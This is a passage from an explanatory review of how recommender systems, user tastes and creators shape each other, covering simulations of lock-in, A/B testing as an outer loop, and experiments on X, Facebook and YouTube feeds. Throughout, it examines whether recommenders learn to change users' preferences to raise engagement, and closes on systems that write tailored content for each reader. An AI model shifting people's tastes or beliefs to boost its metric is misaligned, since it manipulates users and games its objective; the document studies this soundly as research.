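On the news site, context swapping had no significant effect on the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site develop different audiences. If one copy has kept mostly sports readers and another mostly politics readers, a recommender that moves between them faces a different audience each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the best immediate move is the same in every copy.

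### Is a firm that runs A/B tests an outer loop?

Many firms improve their recommenders by a process that looks similar. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) quotes a description of how Netflix did it. Engineers tested a change offline, then ran an A/B test, and gave the new version to all users if the change improved users' behaviour. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing which internal states to induce in users.

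At YouTube, much of this process now runs automatically. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe it as two nested optimisations:

θ\*(Φ) = argmin over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ\* = argmax over Φ of M(θ\*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

The first line describes training, which finds the parameters θ that give the lowest loss L on the logged data D under a configuration Φ. The configuration includes the training algorithm, the network structure and the reward definition. The second line describes the search for the configuration whose trained model does best on the business metrics M in live use, while keeping costs G, such as computing, within a limit C.

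Language-model agents propose changes, screen them offline and choose which ones to test on live traffic. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. The agents run roughly a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process. *RecHarness* (2026) also calls the live stage an outer loop, but its inner loop is the offline screening, not the model's training.

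In one case, an agent changed the reward to include a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. In live tests, this raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17 per cent and a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 per cent. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the new version served users' existing tastes better or changed them, and either could explain the gains.

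A/B testing resembles population-based training in its basic structure. An A/B test scores a version on people who have been using it for days or weeks. If the version changes those people during the test, the change affects its score, even if the version's own training ignored such changes. The firm then builds on the version that scores best. However, the idea that this selection is strong enough to reveal a hidden incentive in a real recommender is conjecture.

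Population-based training copies a learner's parameters directly, so it also copies any trait that arose by luck. YouTube's agents select a configuration and train a new model from it, so a lucky trait will probably disappear unless the configuration tends to reproduce it. A new reward definition could reproduce a trait quite reliably. YouTube's training also already estimates the long-term value of a ranking, so the model is not short-sighted to begin with. The outer loop may only add to a pressure that training already exerts.

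Firms also run far fewer candidates live than the 1,000 learners in the largest simulated populations, and the differences between those candidates are tiny. Some of the metric changes that Wang and colleagues report are too small to distinguish from zero. The better version also doesn't always win. According to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), tests often favour the version that already serves most of the traffic over a new one with a small test group.

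Each simulated recommender had its own audience, whereas the versions in an A/B test share one platform. If one version leads creators to make more gripping videos, the other version can show those videos too. When the firm assigns users to new groups for its next test, they may take the habits they have formed to a different version. This mixing works somewhat like context swapping, so it should weaken selection for slow changes that spread across the platform, but not for changes in individual users that appear before the test ends.

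People can also intervene between the test and the launch. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar system for search ranking in which engineers keep control of the objective, the final review and the live experiments. They could reject a winning version they suspected of changing its users, but a higher score alone would give them no reason to suspect it. To find out whether a firm's tests select for such changes, someone would have to repeat the news-site comparison on a real platform. They would need to measure how much users change under versions that won live tests and under equally accurate versions that engineers chose offline.

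## How do supply and demand come to shape each other?

On the simulated news site, the audience changed but the ten types of article stayed the same. On a video platform the creators respond too, so a shift in viewers' tastes can change what there is to watch, and that can shift tastes again. The loop has four steps:

1. The ranking changes which videos people see.
2. What they see changes what they like, and some of those who dislike it leave.
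3. The choices of the people who remain become training data for the next ranking.
4. Creators notice what people chose and make more of it, so the next ranking draws on a different catalogue.

Researchers tend to model only some of these steps at a time. Their conclusions depend heavily on which steps they include and on how they assume tastes change.

### Tastes that follow supply

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a generator, such as an image model, whose developers keep retraining it on the outputs that users prefer. The generator makes everything on offer, so it takes the place of both the catalogue and the creators. The same equations could describe a video platform only if its creators copied whatever viewers picked last time.

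Let p_t(x) be the share of item x in the generator's output in round t. Each item has a list of features φ(x), scaled to length 1, and users share a single taste vector w_t over the same features. An item's reward r_t(x) is the inner product ⟨w_t, φ(x)⟩, which is high when the item's features line up with users' tastes. In each round the user sees K candidates drawn at random from the output and keeps one. The chance of keeping candidate x_k is

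Pr(x_k) = exp(τ·r_t(x_k)) / Σ_j exp(τ·r_t(x_j))

where the sum runs over all K candidates and τ is the sharpness of choice. With τ near 0 people choose almost at random, and with a large τ they nearly always take the best match. The developers then retrain the generator, and its new output is

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η)·p_ref(x) + η·p_t(x)·H_t(x)

Here p_ref is a fixed set of outside or "reference" data, such as real photographs, and η is the fraction of the training data that comes from the generator itself. H_t(x) is the factor by which users' selection raises or lowers the share of x. When K is very large, it equals exp(τ·r_t(x)) divided by the average of that quantity over the whole output, so items that score above the average gain share. Finally, tastes move towards the new supply:

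w_{t+1} = (1 − β)·w_t + β·φ̄(p_{t+1})

where φ̄(p_{t+1}) is the average of the features in the new output and β is the fraction of the distance that tastes cover in one round. Nobody in this model gets bored or leaves.

Suppose there are two kinds of item, tennis with features (1, 0) and jazz with features (0, 1). Users initially like both equally, so w_0 is (0.5, 0.5), but 55 per cent of the supply is tennis. Let τ be 1, β be 0.5 and K be very large. There is no reference data, so η is 1.

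In the first round both kinds have a reward of 0.5, selection favours neither, and tennis stays at 0.55. But users have now seen more tennis than jazz. Their tastes move halfway from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45), which gives (0.525, 0.475). In the second round tennis therefore has a reward advantage of 0.05. This multiplies its odds against jazz by e^0.05, or about 1.051, and its share rises to 0.562. The loop continues as follows:

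| Round | Share of tennis in supply | Weight of tennis in users' tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.584 | 0.564 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.589 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.622 |
| 9 | 0.902 | 0.840 |

The share of tennis keeps rising towards 1, even though at the start nobody preferred tennis and there was only slightly more of it. This happens only if tastes and supply both change. If tastes never changed, selection would favour neither kind, and tennis would stay at 0.55. If supply never changed, tastes would settle at 0.55 for tennis and 0.45 for jazz.

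The average reward rises from 0.5 towards 1 because users' tastes come to fit what is left. The loss of jazz does them no harm when judged by the tastes they end up with.

### Lock-in

Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data comes from the generator, each item has a possible end state in which it is the entire output and tastes match it exactly. A second theorem gives conditions under which a particular item is certain to reach this state, an outcome they call winner lock-in.

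Let γ be the smallest reward advantage the leading item would have over any rival if tastes matched it exactly. The theorem requires tastes to start within γ/4 of the leading item's features, and the rivals' combined share to start no higher than some ε that is smaller than 1/2, γ/8 and 1 − λ. Each round of selection multiplies a rival's odds against the leading item by at most λ, which is exp(−τγ/2) for very large K. Under these conditions, the rivals' combined share after t rounds is at most (λ/(1 − ε))^t times its starting value.

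In the tennis example γ is 1 and λ is about 0.61, so the strictest limit on ε is 1/8. The theorem therefore applies only when tennis has more than 87.5 per cent of the supply and tastes are within 0.25 of (1, 0). Tennis starts with 55 per cent and a distance of 0.71, so the theorem doesn't predict the early rounds. In the calculation, the loop meets both conditions in round 9, when tennis has 90 per cent of the supply and the distance is 0.23. From then on jazz must lose at least about a third of its remaining share every round. The theorem is a local result, which guarantees that an item close to total dominance will converge to total dominance but not that any small early lead will win.

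It also requires every rival to have different features. If two items have identical features, users can't tell them apart, and one can take share from the other without changing any rewards. So lock-in to a style doesn't always mean lock-in to a single item.

Wei and colleagues then ran the loop with a real image generator and simulated users. In each round the model made 10,000 images in ten classes, the selection rule kept 5,000, and the researchers retrained the model on those. When users initially preferred only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred only cats, cats took over instead. The runs suggest that lock-in happens despite the imperfections of real training, but they are a weak test of whether tastes and supply shape each other. Because tastes began with a single class and moved only 1 per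 cent of the way towards supply each round, the same classes would probably have taken over even if tastes had been fixed.

### Why outside data can stabilise the loop

Reference data adds the same mix of items in every round, whatever users chose in the last one. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough of it there is only one equilibrium, and the system reaches it from any start. The condition is

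η·(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ}

L_p is an upper limit on how strongly selection responds to a change in the generator's previous output, and L_w is the same limit for a change in tastes. Only a fraction η of the new training data passes through selection, so a small η weakens both responses. If two copies of the system start with different outputs and tastes, then under the condition each round shrinks the gap between them by at least a constant factor, and they converge to the same outputs and tastes.

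This condition is very strict. With τ at 1, η must be below about 0.0028, so more than 99.7 per cent of the training data must come from outside. The limits are set for the worst case, and the tennis example needs far less. If the reference data is half tennis and half jazz, an even split is the only equilibrium once reference data makes up more than a third of the total. With only a tenth, there are still two stable outcomes, and the early lead takes tennis to about 91.5 per cent. In the image experiment, with τ at 5 and nine-tenths real images, the ten classes stayed close to equal from either starting taste. The theorem doesn't cover that run either, so stability can extend well beyond what the proof guarantees.

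The equilibrium depends on what the reference data contains, so whoever chooses the data can strongly influence it. Wei and colleagues used this to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8 per cent or more of the output. They assigned these classes higher collection costs than most others. Reference data with an equal mix of all classes met the target when it made up 80 per cent of the training data, at a cost of 65,600 units per round. A mix weighted towards the four classes met the target when it made up 33 per cent, at a cost of 44,043 units. On a video platform, the nearest equivalent might be a quota of videos that editors choose without looking at past clicks.

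### Creators who compete for an audience

Human creators have costs and rivals, unlike the generator in this model. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payments. It holds every user's taste fixed and proves results about what competing creators would make.

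Each creator produces one item, represented by a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. The recommender shows each user the item whose vector has the highest inner product with that user's taste vector. A creator's profit is the number of users shown the item minus a production cost, which is the vector's length raised to a power called the cost exponent.

Suppose half the users care only about tennis and half only about jazz. A specialised item that gives one group a value of 1 has length 1 and costs 1, so serving both groups with separate items costs 2. A single item that gives both groups a value of 1 has length √2. With a cost exponent of 1, it costs about 1.41, which is cheaper than two separate items, but with an exponent of 4 it costs 4, which is more expensive. The two options cost the same at an exponent of 2, which is also the threshold in the theorem.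 Up to 2, there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same compromise genre. Above 2, every equilibrium in which creators follow the same strategy includes more than one genre.

More generally, for two equal groups whose tastes lie at an angle θ to each other, the threshold is 2/(1 − cos θ). It is 2 at a right angle and 4 at 60 degrees, and it grows without limit as the groups' tastes converge. It does not depend on the number of creators. Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that competition drives profits to zero when all creators make one genre, while creators who specialise can earn a profit.

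The formula suggests how a change in tastes could reorganise supply. Suppose the cost exponent is 3 and the two groups' tastes are at right angles, so creators make several genres. If everyone then saw similar recommendations and the angle narrowed to 60 degrees, the threshold would rise to 4, and all creators could settle on one genre. Personalised recommendations that kept the groups' tastes apart would preserve the variety. This example goes beyond the proofs, which apply only to fixed tastes.

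A platform may also steer its creators on purpose. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models an advertising-funded platform that can motivate creators to put in more effort by giving them more exposure. In this model, the platform earns the most when it includes some recommendations that turn out not to suit the viewers who receive them.

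### Creators who write for a ranking model

Real creators rarely know the ranking rule and have to infer it from what does well. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process with language models as the creators. The documents came from six areas: retail, video games, books, web pages, news and debate. Each area had 20 queries, with 5 to 10 documents competing on each.

In every round, one language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) ranked the documents for each query. A simple classifier compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, readability and density of citations, and picked the five most strongly associated with being in the top tenth. A second model (GPT-5.4-mini) then rewrote about 29 per cent of the remaining documents to resemble the top tenth on those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts. A third model (Claude Haiku 4.5)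 scored the accuracy, completeness and usefulness of the documents at five points over the 20 rounds. The ranking model stayed the same throughout.

At the start, documents closer to the winners' profile tended to be slightly better. By round 20 this correlation had fallen in all six areas, by 0.068 on average over five runs, so closeness to that profile had become a weaker sign of quality. In news, for example, the correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.060. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. The documents became little more alike, although CHASE is short for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation".

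Any rewriting might have lowered the correlation, so Gao and colleagues repeated the process in three areas with features picked at random. The correlation then changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the documents imitated winners. Rewriting alone may therefore explain about a third of the fall in news. The correlations were also weak from the start, and the 25 features may leave out things that affect both ranking and quality. The simulation tests only the fourth step of the loop. It has no readers whose tastes could change, and its creators get clearer information about the ranking than real creators could.

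### Narrowing without any change in taste

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated the reverse case, in which the recommender keeps learning and the suppliers do nothing. They used the location records of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of the Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago metropolitan areas. The simulated residents kept their real schedules, but a recommender suggested where to go on each trip for food, within travelling distance and each venue's capacity. It retrained every week for about three years on the previous four months of visits. In the main setting, residents always followed the suggestions, and what they ate did not change their tastes.

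With retraining, simulated residents left 21 to 71 per cent of the venues unvisited over the final six months, depending on the area and the algorithm. When the same algorithms learned only once, at the start, the range was 5 to 30 per cent. Weng and colleagues divide the difference between the two shares by the share with retraining. By this measure, retraining accounts for 55 to 75 per cent of the unvisited venues under every algorithm in every area.

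After four months without a visit, a venue drops out of the training data and the recommender stops suggesting it. If everyone follows the suggestions, the venue can't recover, even if nobody disliked the food. Residents who sometimes ignored the suggestions would bring some venues back into the data, so the simulated losses are probably larger than real ones would be. A "disappeared" venue is only one that no simulated resident visits. No venue closes in the simulation, and many other people in the location data keep visiting the same places as before.

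The losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that already had few visits and, to a lesser extent, in poorer ones. The choice of algorithm also affected how much people of different incomes ate in the same places. The algorithm that best predicted past visits sent people back to places they already knew, and left them 15 to 21 per cent more segregated by income than they were in reality. Two of the others mixed incomes more but concentrated people in the same places.

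Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy in Boston that raises the scores of less popular venues before the recommender makes its suggestions. It cut the share of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent while reducing the recommender's accuracy on past visits by less than 15 per cent. It works somewhat like reference data, since it keeps some visits going to places that a recommender relying only on past choices would have dropped.

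### Tastes that wear out

In the model of Wei and colleagues, the more people see of something, the more they like it, without limit. This is doubtful, since people can tire of a favourite song when they hear it too often. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the marketing scholar Samsun Knight describes a model he published in 2026 in which enjoyment rises with familiarity up to a point, then falls.

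A platform can go wrong here in two ways, the first of which is judging too early. Knight imagines an algorithm in charge of all music discovery in 1978, testing early hip-hop on listeners used to disco and funk. Engagement is low because people need several encounters with a new sound before they enjoy it. The algorithm's prediction is correct for the period it measures, and it stops promoting hip-hop.

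The second is to treat engagement as a fixed property of the music and ignore the platform's effect on it. Such a platform plays a popular genre heavily and correctly predicts that listeners will soon tire of it, but they tire of it because the platform plays it so much. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The predictions can be arbitrarily accurate as long as the platform keeps behaving the same way, even though listeners are much less satisfied than they could be. This equilibrium closely resembles the performatively stable point in Hardt's watch-time example.

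In Knight's model, moderate prediction error makes listeners better off in the long run because they hear less overplayed music and more unfamiliar music. Too much error makes them worse off. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the work is a theoretical model with simulations and contains no data on any platform's subscribers, and that a platform could add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes.

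Whether lock-in happens could depend on the taste rule. If people in the tennis example grew tired of tennis as it became common, jazz would regain some of its appeal, and the share of tennis might level off below 1 or swing back and forth.

Exposure to content may also have little effect on opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates users whose opinions shift according to how long they watch each piece of content, while the range of content stays fixed. Populations that began neutral were more prone to polarisation, but those that began polarised did not become more so. When the content covered many stances, it hardly changed opinions.

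These simulations can't show which taste rule is closest to real behaviour, but Knight's model makes a testable prediction. Systems that pursue short-term engagement should narrow their recommendations and bore their users sooner than human editors do. Salvador proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones and tracking how listeners respond to different amounts of exposure over time.

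## What have studies of real recommenders found?

Studies of real platforms have to test whether recommendations change people, which simulations of feedback loops assume. Arguments about these platforms often conflate four claims: that ranked feeds raise engagement, that they show users something other than what users say they value, that they change what users want or believe, and that creators change what they make in response. Each claim needs its own evidence because a feed might, for example, hold people's attention with posts they dislike without changing their opinions.

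### What users say they value

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared users' values with those expressed in their "For You" feeds on X, formerly Twitter. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model labelled the values the posts expressed. The researchers then estimated how much each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would be promoted to the For You feed.

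They compared the results with each person's own ordering of the values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation with users' values was 0.30 for the posts of followed accounts, but −0.15 for the values that the ranking promoted. So people had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, but when the ranking picked among those accounts' posts, it slightly favoured values that mattered less to them. The correlation for the promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication gave −0.20 and +0.04, so the mismatch may not exist for Republicans.

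These correlations are weak. The promotion estimates also come from a regression over all the participants' feeds, so they describe the ranking's general tendency better than its treatment of any one person. The ranking tended to promote posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring and dependability.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for replies was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they object to, the ranking may show them more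 such posts, which they may then argue with too. The researchers say nobody has yet tested this loop causally. Their data on personal engagement are also limited, with 961 events from 149 people.

The study took a single snapshot of the feeds, so it could not have observed any change over time. Yet *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford HAI news article about the study, claims that the ranking drifts further from what users care about as it gets better at reading their behaviour.

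A person's values also differ from what they want to see on a given evening. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users about individual posts. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

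Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary.) But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the ranked list as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side. Engagement ranking therefore seems to give people what they say they want reasonably well in general, but badly in politics.

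*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of six months of activity on a mobile news app, found that users' declared preferences captured their main interests but not the full range of what they read. A recommender that followed only those preferences would have missed some articles that people were glad to open.

Platforms also have their own reasons to distrust raw engagement. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Google employees on YouTube Shorts, where the same number of seconds watched can mean very different things for a short and a long video. They built a model that separates the viewer's apparent preference from effects such as video length. In live tests, it raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent. If interpreting the same behaviour more accurately can do this, then part of the gap between engagement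 and value is measurement error, and that part can be explained without any change in the audience.

### Do ranked feeds raise engagement?

Ranked feeds usually keep people on a platform longer than chronological feeds do. Twitter's internal tests showed this, according to Milli and colleagues. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones. This substantially reduced their time on the platforms and their activity, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University.

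Improving an existing recommender can also raise engagement. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) reports a randomised test with 516,201 users of a large Asian video platform, in which a changed recommender led to more clicks. The estimated increase stayed nearly the same when the researchers changed the statistical model or left out videos the platform had produced itself.

The effect may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would raise engagement in about a third of months. This is a counterfactual analysis, so it carries less weight than the experiments, but an experiment lasting a few weeks could easily miss such variation.

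### An experiment on opinions

The best evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers, who worked independently of the company, paid American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could study separately what happens when people start using the ranked feed and when they stop.

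The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each effect compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
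| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect except the last was statistically significant when people switched the ranking on, but none was when they switched it off. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the 55th percentile. In raw terms, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the ranking found the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

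The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that For You also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so comparing the two feeds measures the effect of changing the whole feed, not just the order of posts. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts.

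### Did the change last?

The experiment did not directly test the claim, made in a Nature Asia press summary, that the effects on attitudes "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". The people whose opinions moved had switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and the researchers surveyed them at the end of their time on the ranked feed. The people who switched the ranking off were a different group, who had been using it before the study began. Nobody made both switches, so persistence is inferred from the difference between the groups.

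This inference is reasonable, because Gauthier and colleagues found a way the change could last. People who switched to the ranking began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Among the 556 initially chronological users whose follow lists the researchers obtained, 11.7 per cent of those given the ranking followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of the others. The researchers also worked out what a chronological feed would contain for each group. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been given the ranking than for the others, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen many of those posts.

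The null result for switching off is also fairly informative. That comparison included about three times as many people, so the survey would probably have detected a shift back in opinion as large as the other group's shift forward.

But people who had turned the ranking off before the study were, for instance, older and more educated than those who hadn't, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry. The researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one.

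### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such change in users' political attitudes or their feelings towards the other party when they moved to a chronological feed, although the feeds they saw were quite different. According to IDDP's summary, the chronological feed increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and reduced uncivil content on Facebook. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline, and a ranked feed can be better than it in some ways.

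Two other experiments in the same project changed what the feed contained. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, and the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. Removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on attitudes either, according to Andy Guess, one of the researchers, in the Niskanen Center interview *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, takes the results as a sign that adjusting people's feeds can do little to depolarise them.

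Gauthier and colleagues think their results explain the null result for the chronological feed. Facebook users had used the ranked feed for years before the experiment removed it, so they may already have been following accounts it had led them to. In that case, the experiment tested whether the ranking's effects go away when it is removed, and provides little evidence about whether they occurred. This is plausible, but nobody has run the opposite experiment on Facebook, giving the ranked feed to people who had not been using it. X in 2023 was also an unusually political platform with a different owner, and a ranking that promotes one side's posts may shift opinions more than one that promotes both sides' posts.

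Both sets of experiments found that seven weeks to three months of a different feed did little to change people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other side. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change quickly. They also mention an independent study of X in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down the feed changed how people felt about the other party. The content of the feed can therefore affect even these feelings if researchers target it closely enough.

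### Do audiences bring the demand themselves?

In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) use supply and demand to explain the growth of far-right channels. YouTube made it cheap to publish political video and reach an audience, so far-right creators could serve viewers who already wanted such material and had not found it elsewhere. On this view, an extreme channel can grow quickly without any viewer having changed their mind, whereas critics had said for years that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones.

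Later evidence on how people reach these channels fits this account. Milli and colleagues sum up studies in which viewers often arrived through links on other websites or through their own subscriptions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested the recommender more directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real users. Some of the accounts then kept following the user's actual choices, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than those that followed the users' choices, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content.

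The bots can show what the system would recommend, but not whether its recommendations change people's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with human participants in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people, across four experiments, either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on participants' policy attitudes. Exposure was brief, so the experiments are stronger evidence against quick persuasion than against slow change over months of use.

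The audit of the news app found a similar pattern outside video. In the raw logs, the articles the app recommended were more diverse than the ones people clicked on. Some mismatch remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of articles. Their figures apply to a single app.

These studies make it hard to argue that recommendations are the main reason people watch extreme videos, but recommendations may still have helped create the demand. When a viewer reaches a channel through a subscription, the studies count this as the viewer's own choice, even if an earlier recommendation led to the subscription. The experiment on X found that recommendations influenced whom people followed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their chronological baseline, since the ranking had influenced some of the follows it was based on. To find out whether recommendations helped create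 the demand, researchers would need to observe people from their first days on a platform, before the recommender influenced their subscriptions.

This literature has much less evidence on tastes outside politics. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites 2013 work by Adomavicius and colleagues, in which recommendations moved consumers' own ratings towards the system's predictions. This resembles Hardt's watch-time example, on a small scale and in people, but a changed rating does not establish a lasting change in taste.

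### What creators do in response

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family. It called these "meaningful social interactions", and the new ranking gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used internal company documents to describe what followed, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*.

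According to the documents, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged and sensational because this drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative, and attributed this to the ranking change. Staff proposed fixes, but Mark Zuckerberg resisted some because he worried people would use Facebook less. The company replied that the ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

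The reply addresses a broader claim than the one in the documents. A party can change its posts to suit a ranking even if political division has older causes. The evidence for this narrower claim is testimony, and the party had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for its own negative campaigning. There was also no comparison group of parties that posted under the old ranking during the same months. The testimony is still stronger than most evidence about suppliers, because the people who changed their posts named the ranking as their reason. The case can be explained without a learning system that discovered the value of outrage, since Facebook chose the weights and the parties worked out what those weights rewarded.

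Suppliers may also respond to a ranking in a way its designers want. X's Community Notes lets volunteers write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. It once selected notes by majority vote, but later adopted a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares matched samples of contributors from the two periods. Many of the same people wrote and rated notes in both, so the comparison can help distinguish a change in their behaviour from a change in which notes the algorithm picked. The study attributes a fall in polarisation to the new algorithm, though other changes to the platform or its users at the time could have contributed.

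Experiments that give different feeds to different users are badly suited to finding such effects. Every feed in the Facebook experiments drew on posts written for the usual ranking. Milli and colleagues note the same limitation in their own audit, where the ranking's influence on the tone of political posts could be larger than they measured if users have learned to write what it rewards.

### Has any recommender learned to change tastes because it paid?

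None of these studies shows that a deployed recommender did this. The X experiment comes closest, because the same feed raised engagement and changed opinions, but the two effects may be unrelated. The ranked feed also contained more entertainment, so people may have used X more because of the entertainment and become more conservative because of the political posts. The change of opinion would have served the recommender's objective only if it increased engagement itself, and the experiment could not isolate that effect.

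Even a change in users that raises engagement could be an accident. A ranking that promotes whatever gets many replies would favour provocative posts even if users' preferences could not be influenced, so it would not be exploiting tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. The conservative tilt does not show that the system learned a strategy either. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar tilt on Twitter years before Elon Musk bought it. The tilt could reflect which posts attract engagement, how engineers set the weights, or what the owners prefer.

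The details Twitter published about its ranking in 2023 make such a strategy less likely for the model itself. The model predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as a reply or two minutes spent reading, but not how active the user would be the next month. Choosing between versions with A/B tests could still favour a ranking that changes people. An outside researcher can compare the resulting feeds, but only someone able to retrain the model could find out what it would have learned from users whose tastes stayed fixed.

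## What happens when the system writes the content?

A recommender can only show people what somebody has already made. If no creator has made a video that would keep a particular viewer up past midnight, the recommender can only offer the closest match, and creators may take weeks to notice the gap. A language model that writes its own posts, adverts or replies can instead produce a new text for each reader, fitting the tone, the argument and even the facts to the information it has about that reader.

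When the system writes the content, retraining it changes the supply directly, which shortens the loop between supply and demand. Some checks also disappear. A ranking system can spread a false claim only if someone has published it, but a system that writes can introduce the claim itself. Thousands of people see a popular video and can object to it, while a reply written for one reader may be seen by nobody else.

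### Training on users' approval

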